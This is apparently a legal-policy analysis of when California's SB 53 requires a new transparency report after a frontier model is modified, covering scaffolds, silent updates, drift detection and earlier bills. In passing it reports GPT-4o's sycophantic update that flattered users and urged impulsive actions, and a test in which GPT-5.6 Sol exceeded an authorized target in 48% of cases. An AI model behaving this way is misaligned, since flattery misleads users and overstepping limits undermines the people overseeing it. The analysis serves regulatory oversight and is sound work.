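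Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The February card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for details of the architecture and training data. So Google would probably consider Gemini 3.1 Pro a later version of an existing model, despite its new number.

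Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly meets the performance condition, since its ARC-AGI-2 score more than doubled. The risk condition is harder to judge. Google found that the model remained below all of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If Google already had those results on February 12, it could reasonably have concluded that its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro still held. But the older report would have given readers an outdated picture of the model's skills. On a set of AI research tasks, for example, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is the human reference level.

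### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example than Deep Think, because only the supporting software changed. On September 3, the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). A harness is the scaffold that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules.

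ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, describes both setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

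Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

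| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses was 35.9 points when both ran at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. In this case, better memory improved the results far more than extra reasoning did. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

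Both of Astra's scores come from the same version of the model. OpenAI says it already uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding product. Programmers who buy access to an OpenAI model can choose whether to use them, and it would be strange if that choice created a second version of the model with its own transparency report.

If OpenAI had instead first sold Astra without these features and then switched them on for everyone in October, customers would have received a much more capable product with the same name and weights. It is unclear whether the Act would require a new transparency report in that case.

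### Why a higher score may not mean more risk

The October change in that example would not necessarily raise catastrophic risk. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns small games, and ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Better memory could plausibly help with a long cyberattack, but a puzzle-game score doesn't measure how much.

Google's cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think provide more direct evidence. After accounting for running costs, Google found that the model did considerably worse with the mode. Even when Google used a lot of computing power, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable. Yet the same mode had added 7.5 points on ARC-AGI-2. Google ran these cybersecurity tests itself, and they cover only one kind of danger. Its other results compare Deep Think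 with the older Gemini 3 Pro, so they do not separate the effect of the mode from that of the new model.

Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tests, scoring 100% against 78.5% on ExploitBench and 42.4% against 30.3% on ExploitGym, according to Willison. These results are more relevant to the Act than the game scores, but they compare two models. To learn whether a scaffold had increased the danger, a developer would need to run the same tests on one model with both scaffolds.

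### "System" and "other software"

If a scaffold greatly increased the danger, the developer's duty to publish a new report would depend on the Act's wording. The argument for requiring a report starts with the definition of an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system." Weights do nothing until software runs them, so a working system must include some software. If a court accepts this, the developer would have to justify excluding the software that runs several attempts or manages the model's memory. In a product like Deep Think, customers cannot separate that software from the model.

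Developers also assess danger partly by what a model can do as part of a larger system. Google expects that faster AI research will come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone." OpenAI puts a model in its highest tier for biological risk if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A report that covered only the model's weights would omit part of the risk these companies say they are trying to measure.

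The argument against requiring a report relies on the Act's narrower definitions. A frontier model is a kind of foundation model, and the Act defines both by their training. Training sets a model's weights, and most scaffolds are ordinary software that engineers write. The compute rule also lists "other material modifications" after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the weights. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. That reading gives the argument limited support here, because the rule only adds up training compute.

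The phrase "other software" in the definition of deployment also helps developers somewhat. It separates the model from whatever the customer adds, but doesn't settle the status of software that the developer builds into the product.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model and a scaffold together if the model materially contributes. Because the definition covers foreseeable risks, a large developer should already consider likely scaffolds when it assesses the model for its first report. The Act therefore appears to treat scaffolds mainly as a subject for the risk assessment rather than as changes to the model.

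On balance, the developers' reading is stronger for most scaffolds. The case for a new report is strongest when a developer sells a powerful scaffold and a model as a single product under one name, because a court could plausibly treat that product as the "system." Even then, the definitions based on training would give the developer a serious defense.

An exemption for scaffolds would be hard for outsiders to check. In the week before Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, commentators debated Deep Think on the assumption, apparently wrong, that it was Gemini 3 Pro with a better scaffold. A company that wanted to delay a report could describe a retrained model as a new mode, and customers could not inspect the weights. Naming the underlying model on the day of release would mostly solve this problem, but the Act does not expressly require it for a release that the developer considers exempt.

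### Whether the first report can allow for better scaffolds

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued during the Deep Think dispute that critics were focusing on the wrong release, because anyone willing to spend enough on computing power could already build a scaffold that outperformed Deep Think. He thought developers should therefore test a model with, for example, a very good scaffold and $1,000 of computing power per task. Releasing a mode like Deep Think later would then add little risk beyond giving casual users easier access to good scaffolds.

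The post that quotes Brown replies that building a good scaffold is difficult and expensive, so a malicious user who can buy one gains a real advantage. If Google's scaffold was no better than what others could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with something similar at launch. If it was appreciably better, it needed its own tests. The reply is convincing and compatible with Brown's proposal, since both would require developers to test beyond the scaffold they sell.

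Scaffolds from outside companies make such testing more important. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its open-source software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a listed 30.16% to 99.95%. The claim comes from the software's maker and has not been independently confirmed. If it is roughly right, an outside company produced a gain of almost 70 points after the model's launch. A company that only builds scaffolds is not a frontier developer, and Anthropic would not have released anything new, so neither would owe a new report, and only the original report could warn the public about the combination's risks.

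Google and OpenAI both make some allowance for this. Google tries to use suitable scaffolds and extra computing power in its evaluations, so that they reflect systems other people are likely to build. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound and adds safety margins. But if a developer states only that scores could rise, readers can't tell how large a rise its safety case can withstand. A report would be more useful if it described the best scaffold tested, the computing budget, the number of agents working together, and the margin between the results and the developer's danger threshold.

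This approach also answers the objection that developers add tools too often to repeat a full risk assessment each time. A company that clearly described the range it had tested could quickly see that a new file reader or calendar connection falls within it. It would need to retest only for unusual changes, such as a product that lets 500 agents share memory when the original tests used only one agent.

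### When the original report goes out of date

A later scaffold makes a report misleading if the scaffold removes a limitation that the report's conclusions depend on. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misalignment, partly because it had found no evidence that the model could work independently over long periods. If a new memory system later let the same weights work unsupervised for several days, the system card would still describe the weights accurately, but OpenAI's stated reason for leaving out the safeguards would no longer apply.

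Small improvements can have this effect in long tasks. If an attack has 50 steps and a model completes each step 95% of the time, it finishes the whole attack in about 8% of attempts. If better memory raises reliability to 99% per step, it finishes in about 61%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attack. A test of individual steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, so a developer needs to test complete tasks as well.

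A scaffold can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models went beyond an authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. If OpenAI later sold a product that had many copies of Astra working together, and it exceeded its limits in 10% of cases, readers could no longer rely on the earlier result.

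OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a model's risks. Publishing those conditions would let customers and researchers recognize when a new scaffold had met one of them. Under the narrower reading of SB 53, OpenAI could still decline to publish a new report in California, although its rule for models under European law covers integrations that materially increase risk. Google checks for material changes in capability after it finishes a post-training run, so a scaffold released months later would not automatically prompt that check.

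## GPT-4o in April 2025: updates under an unchanged name

When a company retrains a model and keeps the old name, customers often can't tell that it has changed. OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o this way, and one update, in April 2025, went badly enough that the company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened. This was five months before Newsom signed SB 53. GPT-4o may also fall below the Act's compute threshold, and neither account gives its training compute. The case is still a good test of the Act's wording, because companies rarely explain a routine update in this much detail.

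### The update and its reversal

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

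The update changed the model's weights through new post-training. OpenAI combined several changes, including a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

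Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

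OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. That promise covers more updates than SB 53 does, but it does not include a summary of catastrophic risk. OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, and SB 53 holds a company only to the commitments in its frontier AI framework.

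### Whether a similar update would need a report

A large developer that made the same kind of update today to a model above the compute threshold would have to publish a transparency report if the modification was substantial. Keeping the old name would not exempt it, because the release trigger does not depend on a name or an announcement. Customers would receive new weights, so the developer would be deploying a modified version under any reading of "model."

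The April 2025 update was probably a substantial modification in the ordinary English sense. It changed how the model responded to users, and OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The Act also does not limit the trigger for a new report to changes in catastrophic risk, which smaller developers' reports do not cover.

But a new report on this update would have contained little new information. The languages, outputs and intended uses had not changed, and a large developer's risk summary covers only catastrophic risk. Encouraging reckless decisions can seriously harm individual users, and the total harm across millions of users could be large, but the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large-scale harm from a single incident. A court that measured the change by its effect on catastrophic risk and on the accuracy of the last report would probably not require a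 new report.

That conclusion would change if the update's sycophancy had also made the model more likely to help with a weapon. A developer could check by repeating its tests of dangerous requests. It would have to run them on the finished update, with all the changes combined, because the changes to GPT-4o had caused no obvious trouble separately.

An honest belief that an update is minor does not clearly protect a developer, because the duty in subdivision (c) does not depend on what the developer knows. The same section includes a good-faith exception, but only for false or misleading statements. A company in OpenAI's position, whose tests missed a large change, could therefore have missed the deadline before it knew a report was due.

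The A/B test makes the deadline uncertain, because users in the test are third parties who receive the new version before the official release. The developer's primary purpose is evaluation, which the Act exempts, but the users are asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet and may not know that they are in a test. Whose purpose counts made little difference for Mythos Preview, but here it determines whether the deadline falls at the start of the test or at the official release. The developer's purpose is the more natural reading, because the exception describes why a developer makes a model available. A court should be less willing to accept that this purpose was evaluation if the "test" reached half of all users for two months.

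The rollback would not have needed a new report, because it returned customers to a version they already had, and any earlier report on that version would still describe it.

### Small updates that add up

People noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because it appeared in a single release. A change spread over several updates is harder to notice, and whether it ever leads to a report can depend on which earlier version the developer compares it with.

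A hypothetical model scores 20% on a test of dangerous capability when its developer publishes a transparency report. The developer then releases five updates, each adding 6 points. The developer's internal rule requires a new report only after a gain of at least 10 points.

| Hypothetical version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last reported version | Report under the second comparison? |
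|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | – | – | Already published |
| Update 1 | 26% | 6 | 6 | No |
| Update 2 | 32% | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| Update 3 | 38% | 6 | 6 | No |
| Update 4 | 44% | 6 | 12 | Yes |
| Update 5 | 50% | 6 | 6 | No |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, the only public report still describes a model at 20% when the model reaches 50%. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it publishes two more reports, and the public figure is always less than 10 points behind the current one. Comparing with the previous version also lets a developer avoid a report by splitting a 12-point gain into two 6-point updates released a week apart.

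The Act's phrase "an existing frontier model" fits both comparisons. The developer could say that the existing model is the one customers are using when the update arrives. But Update 5 is plainly a modified version of the original too, and the word "an" does not limit the comparison to the latest release. The difficulty with this second reading is that every version from Update 2 onward differs from the original by more than 10 points, so each would need its own report even if the developer had just published one.

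The requirement for developers' frameworks refers to when "models are substantially modified." This phrase describes the state a model has reached, not the size of one update, so it slightly favors counting changes together. The law's purpose is still the better argument, and it favors comparing a model with the last reported version. Google and Anthropic already use roughly similar baselines in their own policies.

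There is also a statistical reason to prefer it. If the test has 100 independent questions, the difference between scores of 20% and 26% has a standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) of about 6 points, as large as the gain. A developer could honestly conclude after each update that it had found no clear improvement. The 30-point difference between the original and Update 5 is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. A longer test would make the small gains easier to detect. With 1,000 questions, a 6-point gain would be about three times its standard error.

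Tests of behavior have the same problem. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems safely, suggests measuring the share of requests for which the outcome changes between consecutive versions, for example from a refusal to an answer. If each of five updates changes the outcome for 4% of requests, the last version could differ from the first on as many as 20% of them, or on none if later updates reversed the earlier changes. The developer can find out only by comparing the first and last versions directly. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure also misses changes in the content of answers, so it might not have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

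### What the name of a model tells customers

Outsiders cannot ask for a missing report if they don't know a model has changed. Programmers who use a model through its API, the interface that connects it to their software, can often choose a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06," which is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Developers also offer aliases, shorter names that they can redirect to newer versions.

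*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek documented each one, but a customer who looked only at the name would have missed them all.

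Chatbot users get even less information. Seven of the nine companies ran a chatbot as well as an API, and none of the seven disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. Eight of the nine kept a public changelog, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety, such as changes in what the model refuses.

Abraham and Bucknall also tried to match each company's latest safety evaluation with the model it was selling, and found that outsiders could not confirm the match for any company. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main," but does not link either name to the snapshot dated August 7, 2025, that the API offered. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, but customers still had to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters they were using matched the tested ones. One researcher did all the scoring, although a coauthor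 checked the evidence, and the study covers only what companies publish, not what they do internally.

SB 53 does little to fix this, because a transparency report must give the model's release date but not a version number or snapshot name. After a silent update, the old report stays online under a name that now refers to a different model. If the update greatly increased the danger, leaving the old risk summary in place might breach the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could answer that the summary was true when written and that it reasonably thought the update was minor.

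### How outsiders detect a change

People can look for changes in a model without the developer's help by testing it repeatedly. In an early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Any retest needs a check like this because a model's output is partly random. OpenAI had labeled the March and June models as different versions, so the study showed how much a product could change in three months but did not detect an unannounced update.

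Testing whole answers takes many questions and costs too much for constant monitoring. Newer methods need only one token, which is a word or part of a word. A model chooses its next token by assigning a probability to every candidate, and some companies let customers see the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over two adjacent sets of 24 readings and flagged only unusually large shifts. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small models that the researchers altered themselves.

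The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one company, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Only three involved models with private weights. One of these was xAI's Grok 4, which appeared to change between July and October 2025. None of the 19 endpoints at OpenAI showed a change, although a copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service did. The researchers had asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI did not reply, and two others declined to give details.

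Many companies do not reveal these probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the visible reply. It searches for short prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied in probability. At the setting that makes a model's choices least random, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts can produce either of the two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so that one token appears every time.

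If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so the researchers used five prompts instead of one. If nothing has changed, the chance that all five give three matching replies is about one in a thousand. The researchers checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Checking an endpoint every hour costs an estimated 52 cents a year. But the researchers chose endpoints partly for their low prices, so the results are little evidence of how often the largest developers change their best models.

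Researchers sometimes infer a silent update from much weaker evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in eight runs with GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot in May 2026 but not in eight more that June. It concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference was too large to attribute to chance, but a change in the hosting software could also have caused it, and OpenAI has not confirmed any update.

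### Changed behavior and changed capability

These methods are almost too sensitive for SB 53. They can flag a single step of fine-tuning, which is far from a substantial modification. They can also flag a change of computer chips, and neither of the one-token methods can distinguish the two. A flagged change gives outsiders a reason to question the developer or run fuller tests, but it can't establish that a new report is due.

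Even fuller tests can fail to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 in two rounds, two months apart, using the same API name. The mix of helpful and harmful behavior had flipped by the second round. That is a serious change for users, but it doesn't show that the model had gained or lost any ability. GPT-4o likewise didn't need new knowledge to start flattering users.

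The wording of a test can also make a model appear to have changed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave very different yes-or-no verdicts depending on whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. Most of that difference came from a bias toward the word "no," and the rest from the order of the options. If a retest recorded only yes or no, a shift in such a bias could look like a change in the model's judgment.

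A loss of refusals can make the old summary of catastrophic risk wrong, just as a new capability can. Outsiders can usually measure refusals but have much more trouble measuring the capabilities those refusals hide. Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it.

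### When the developer does not know what changed

In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium so that users would wait less. On March 26, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning available. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and later found that it lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. The company had reversed all three changes by April 20. It had explained the first in a message inside the product,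 but its post mentions no notice at the time of the other two.

None of this would have required a transparency report. The weights were the same, and the changes made the product less capable. Restoring the higher effort setting on April 7 made it more capable again, but only to a level users could already select.

The bug shows a practical limit of the release trigger, because a developer cannot publish a report before a change that it doesn't know it is making. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Suppose a similar bug had switched off a filter for questions about biological weapons. Even if a court considered that a substantial modification, the report would come too late to warn anyone. The developer might not have to tell the state either, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires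 actual harm. A filter that failed for two weeks without injuring anyone would probably not qualify.

Unauthorized changes raise the same difficulty. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts three times in 2025, and the company blamed rogue employees for two of those changes. The xAI staff responsible for publishing reports would not have known to prepare one.

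Abraham and Bucknall propose separate duties for different kinds of change. A developer would repeat its full evaluation after a large shift in capability or refusals, update its documentation after a measurable drift in behavior, and log, within a fixed period, any change to components such as system prompts and filters. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that a company could tune its model to the tests that trigger a report. The log is the most useful part for updates like those to GPT-4o and Claude Code. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether a change was substantial, and a developer could log an accidental change as soon as it discovered one.

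## How other laws define a modified model

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used different tests to decide when a changed AI model needs new legal attention. Some tests are based on the computing power used to make the change, and others on the change's effect on performance or risk. One California bill covered even unmodified copies of a model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and publishes a report on it. Months later, it fine-tunes the model with another 10^24 operations, a quarter of one percent of the original compute, and sells the result with a new scaffold that adds memory and tools. The new release finishes far more long programming tasks than the old one, mostly because of the scaffold. It is uncertain whether SB 53 requires a second report, because the scaffold probably did not modify the model, and the fine-tuning, which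 did change the weights, had only a modest effect.

### SB 1047 and its derivatives

Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly grave harms, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it focused on large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

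The bill called the models it regulated "covered models." The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) extends many of the same duties to a "covered model derivative," which could be any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million;
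- a copy combined with other software.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than that, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer.

The release in the example would have been a derivative only because of its scaffold. The bill defined a large training run as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At that rate, 10^24 operations cost about $1 million, far below the $10 million condition, so the fine-tuned model alone would fit none of the four categories. This is strange, since an unmodified copy does fit, and it was probably a drafting mistake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1047*, describes the 3 × 10^25 test for new covered models without a cost condition. The drafters may have added the dollar figure to both definitions without noticing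 its effect on derivatives.

An earlier draft used a percentage instead of a fixed number. The June 5, 2024, version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) did not count a model as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used for the original. Before that change, only a model trained entirely independently was not a derivative, so a company could have retrained someone else's model at enormous expense and still have produced a derivative. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the commentator thezvi, discusses the change under the heading "The Big Fix."

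The two methods treat large models differently. Fine-tuning the example's model with 5 × 10^25 operations would use 12.5% of its original compute, so the result would be a derivative under the June draft but could be a new covered model under the later text. A percentage threshold rises with the original model's compute, but a company that downloads a model may not know how much compute was used to train it. A fixed threshold avoids that problem but becomes stricter as models grow. The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, and 3% for one trained with 10^27.

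Both limits served mainly to divide responsibility between companies. They had little to do with informing the public, because SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, but not a report for each release. Before releasing a covered model or a derivative, or using one internally for anything much beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess the danger, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. But the assessment clause named only the covered model, so a developer could have argued that its original assessment was still enough for the derivative.

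### What SB 1047 suggests about SB 53

SB 1047 also defined "post-training modification." In AGORA's text, the definition covers modifying a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards against misuse, and integration into other software. This definition would have settled most of the doubts about Claude Fable's safeguards and Gemini's Deep Think mode.

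Wiener had this language available when he wrote SB 53 but did not use it. A developer could argue from this omission that the Legislature gave "modified" a narrower meaning in the later law, one that excludes scaffolds and filters, but it would be a mistake to rely heavily on that argument.

The Legislature passed SB 1047 with the broad definition. Newsom's veto message criticized the bill's focus on size and cost, not its treatment of modifications. SB 53 is also a different kind of law, which requires disclosure in place of most of SB 1047's safety duties.

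SB 53's definition of deployment keeps part of SB 1047's language and roughly matches that bill's list of derivatives. Under SB 1047, combining a model with software produced a derivative that the developer had to consider, whereas SB 53 describes the combination as something a third party may do with the model after receiving it. This change adds a little support to the developers' reading of "other software."

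### How the trigger entered SB 53

When the Senate passed SB 53 in May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments on July 8 added the requirement to publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified model, along with a clause requiring developers to explain their own test for substantial modification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described both provisions in its analysis for a July 16 hearing. The analysis also reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups list the transparency report among the amendments' consequences.

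The title "Transparency in Frontier AI Act" and the trigger had been in the bill for almost two months when it was amended on September 5. Those amendments changed the wording, but a Senate floor analysis from September credits them with enacting the Act.

| Text in 2025 | When a report is due | What the developer must explain |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Deploying a new foundation model or a substantially modified version of one | When a model is modified enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report" |
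| Committee amendments, July 16 | The same, with the words "covered by the large developer's safety and security protocol" added | The same |
| September 5 | Deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one | When a model is modified enough to require disclosures |

The committee's addition would have given developers a second decision, which was whether to include a model in their protocol. The July bill let a company leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, so it could apparently have avoided a report on a model by excluding it. The September text dropped this wording and relied on the compute threshold, which a company cannot change in its own document.

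The removal of "additional assessments" matters more. The July version would have required a company to say when it planned to retest a changed model, as well as when it planned to publish. The clause therefore had an obvious use without letting the company define its own legal duty, which supports reading the final version as a rule about disclosing a method. But the final version no longer requires the company to say when it will retest. The developer in the example could publish a second report that summarizes the first round of tests, provided its framework did not call for a second round.

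Another July provision let a developer reuse its earlier explanation for deploying a model if the reasons had not materially changed. The drafters apparently expected some releases to need a report even when the case for accepting the risk was the same as before. This is weak evidence against a trigger that depends only on risk, because the provision also applied to new models and is not in the final Act.

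### Why developers got to write the test

The July analysis gives no specific reason for leaving the test to developers. It says of the bill's required plans in general that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and has companies explain what they do. Supporters likewise presented the bill in their letter as an alternative to dictating technical standards. Leaving the test to developers fits that design, which is probably the whole explanation, though none of the analyses states it.

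Industry pressure is a less convincing explanation because the text already contained the clause when the trade groups responded to it and asked for protocols that could adapt to new science. Companies may have lobbied privately before July 8, but the published letters cannot show whether they did.

Neither the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, nor the Chamber of Commerce coalition complained that "substantially modified" had no definition, at least in their letters as the committee reproduced them. They did criticize other wording. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague, and the coalition complained about several other terms. The Chamber of Progress also objected to publishing reports on substantially modified models, arguing that the reports could expose business secrets and help attackers. The coalition wanted the new report eliminated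 altogether and asked lawmakers to accept existing model cards with a high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside testing. The final Act granted much of that request.

Lawmakers also removed wording that would have discouraged vague tests. The July bill required a protocol to describe each item "in specific detail," which the trade groups opposed. The final Act requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each item. OpenAI never directly explains in its framework how it identifies a substantially modified model, and that omission would have been much harder to defend under the July wording.

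The bill also lost a requirement for annual outside audits, which would have begun in 2030. Besides checking compliance, the auditor would have reported any part of a protocol that was too unclear to determine whether the company had followed it. A test consisting of little more than the word "materially" might well have drawn such a finding. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the September removal of audits among the changes meant to address opposition. The committee heard the bill again on September 11 because the Assembly had amended it so heavily since July, according to its chair in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

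The July bill let the attorney general write regulations only on who counted as a large developer. Even that version gave no official the power to define what triggers a new transparency report.

### Borrowing the definition in AB 2013

AB 2013, a California law that Newsom signed in 2024, defines almost the same phrase as the one in SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before they make a system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public in California. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance," including through retraining or fine-tuning.

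The new release in the example fairly clearly meets this definition. It performs much better on long programming tasks, and AB 2013 covers a generative AI "system or service," so the scaffold counts along with the weights. The developer would have to update its data summary before the release. The definition would probably also have covered GPT-4o's April 2025 update, because that update changed how the model responded to users.

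There is a reasonable argument for using the older law's definition in SB 53 cases, because courts often read statutes on related subjects together. The two laws also took effect on the same day, and SB 53's drafters plainly knew about the older one, since the bill's official summary describes it.

The arguments against applying AB 2013's full definition to SB 53 are stronger. By its terms, the definition applies only to AB 2013, and the Legislature could easily have added a cross-reference to SB 53. The laws also regulate different things. SB 53 requires a report on a modified "model," and replacing that word with "system or service" would settle the dispute over scaffolds by changing the statute. A broad trigger is also considerably more burdensome under SB 53, which requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, than under AB 2013, which only requires developers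 to revise a description of their data.

Companies might also object, less convincingly, that a borrowed definition would make their own published tests pointless. A company could still explain how it measures performance and how large a change it considers material, which is roughly what a reader would want to know.

A court could reasonably borrow only the test from AB 2013 and ask whether the update materially changed the functionality or performance of the model itself. Under that test, the fine-tuning in the example would probably not be a substantial modification, because it had only a modest effect without the scaffold. AB 2013's definition would also be useful evidence that California lawmakers think fine-tuning can substantially modify a model, however little compute it takes, and that they do not distinguish sharply between "substantial" and "material."

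A series of small updates could still fall outside AB 2013's definition just as easily, because the law does not specify which earlier version to use for comparison. "Performance" is also an imperfect measure of danger. An update that made a chatbot much better at poetry might qualify, while one that made it slightly better at helping with a pathogen might not.

### Europe's rule for updating a model report

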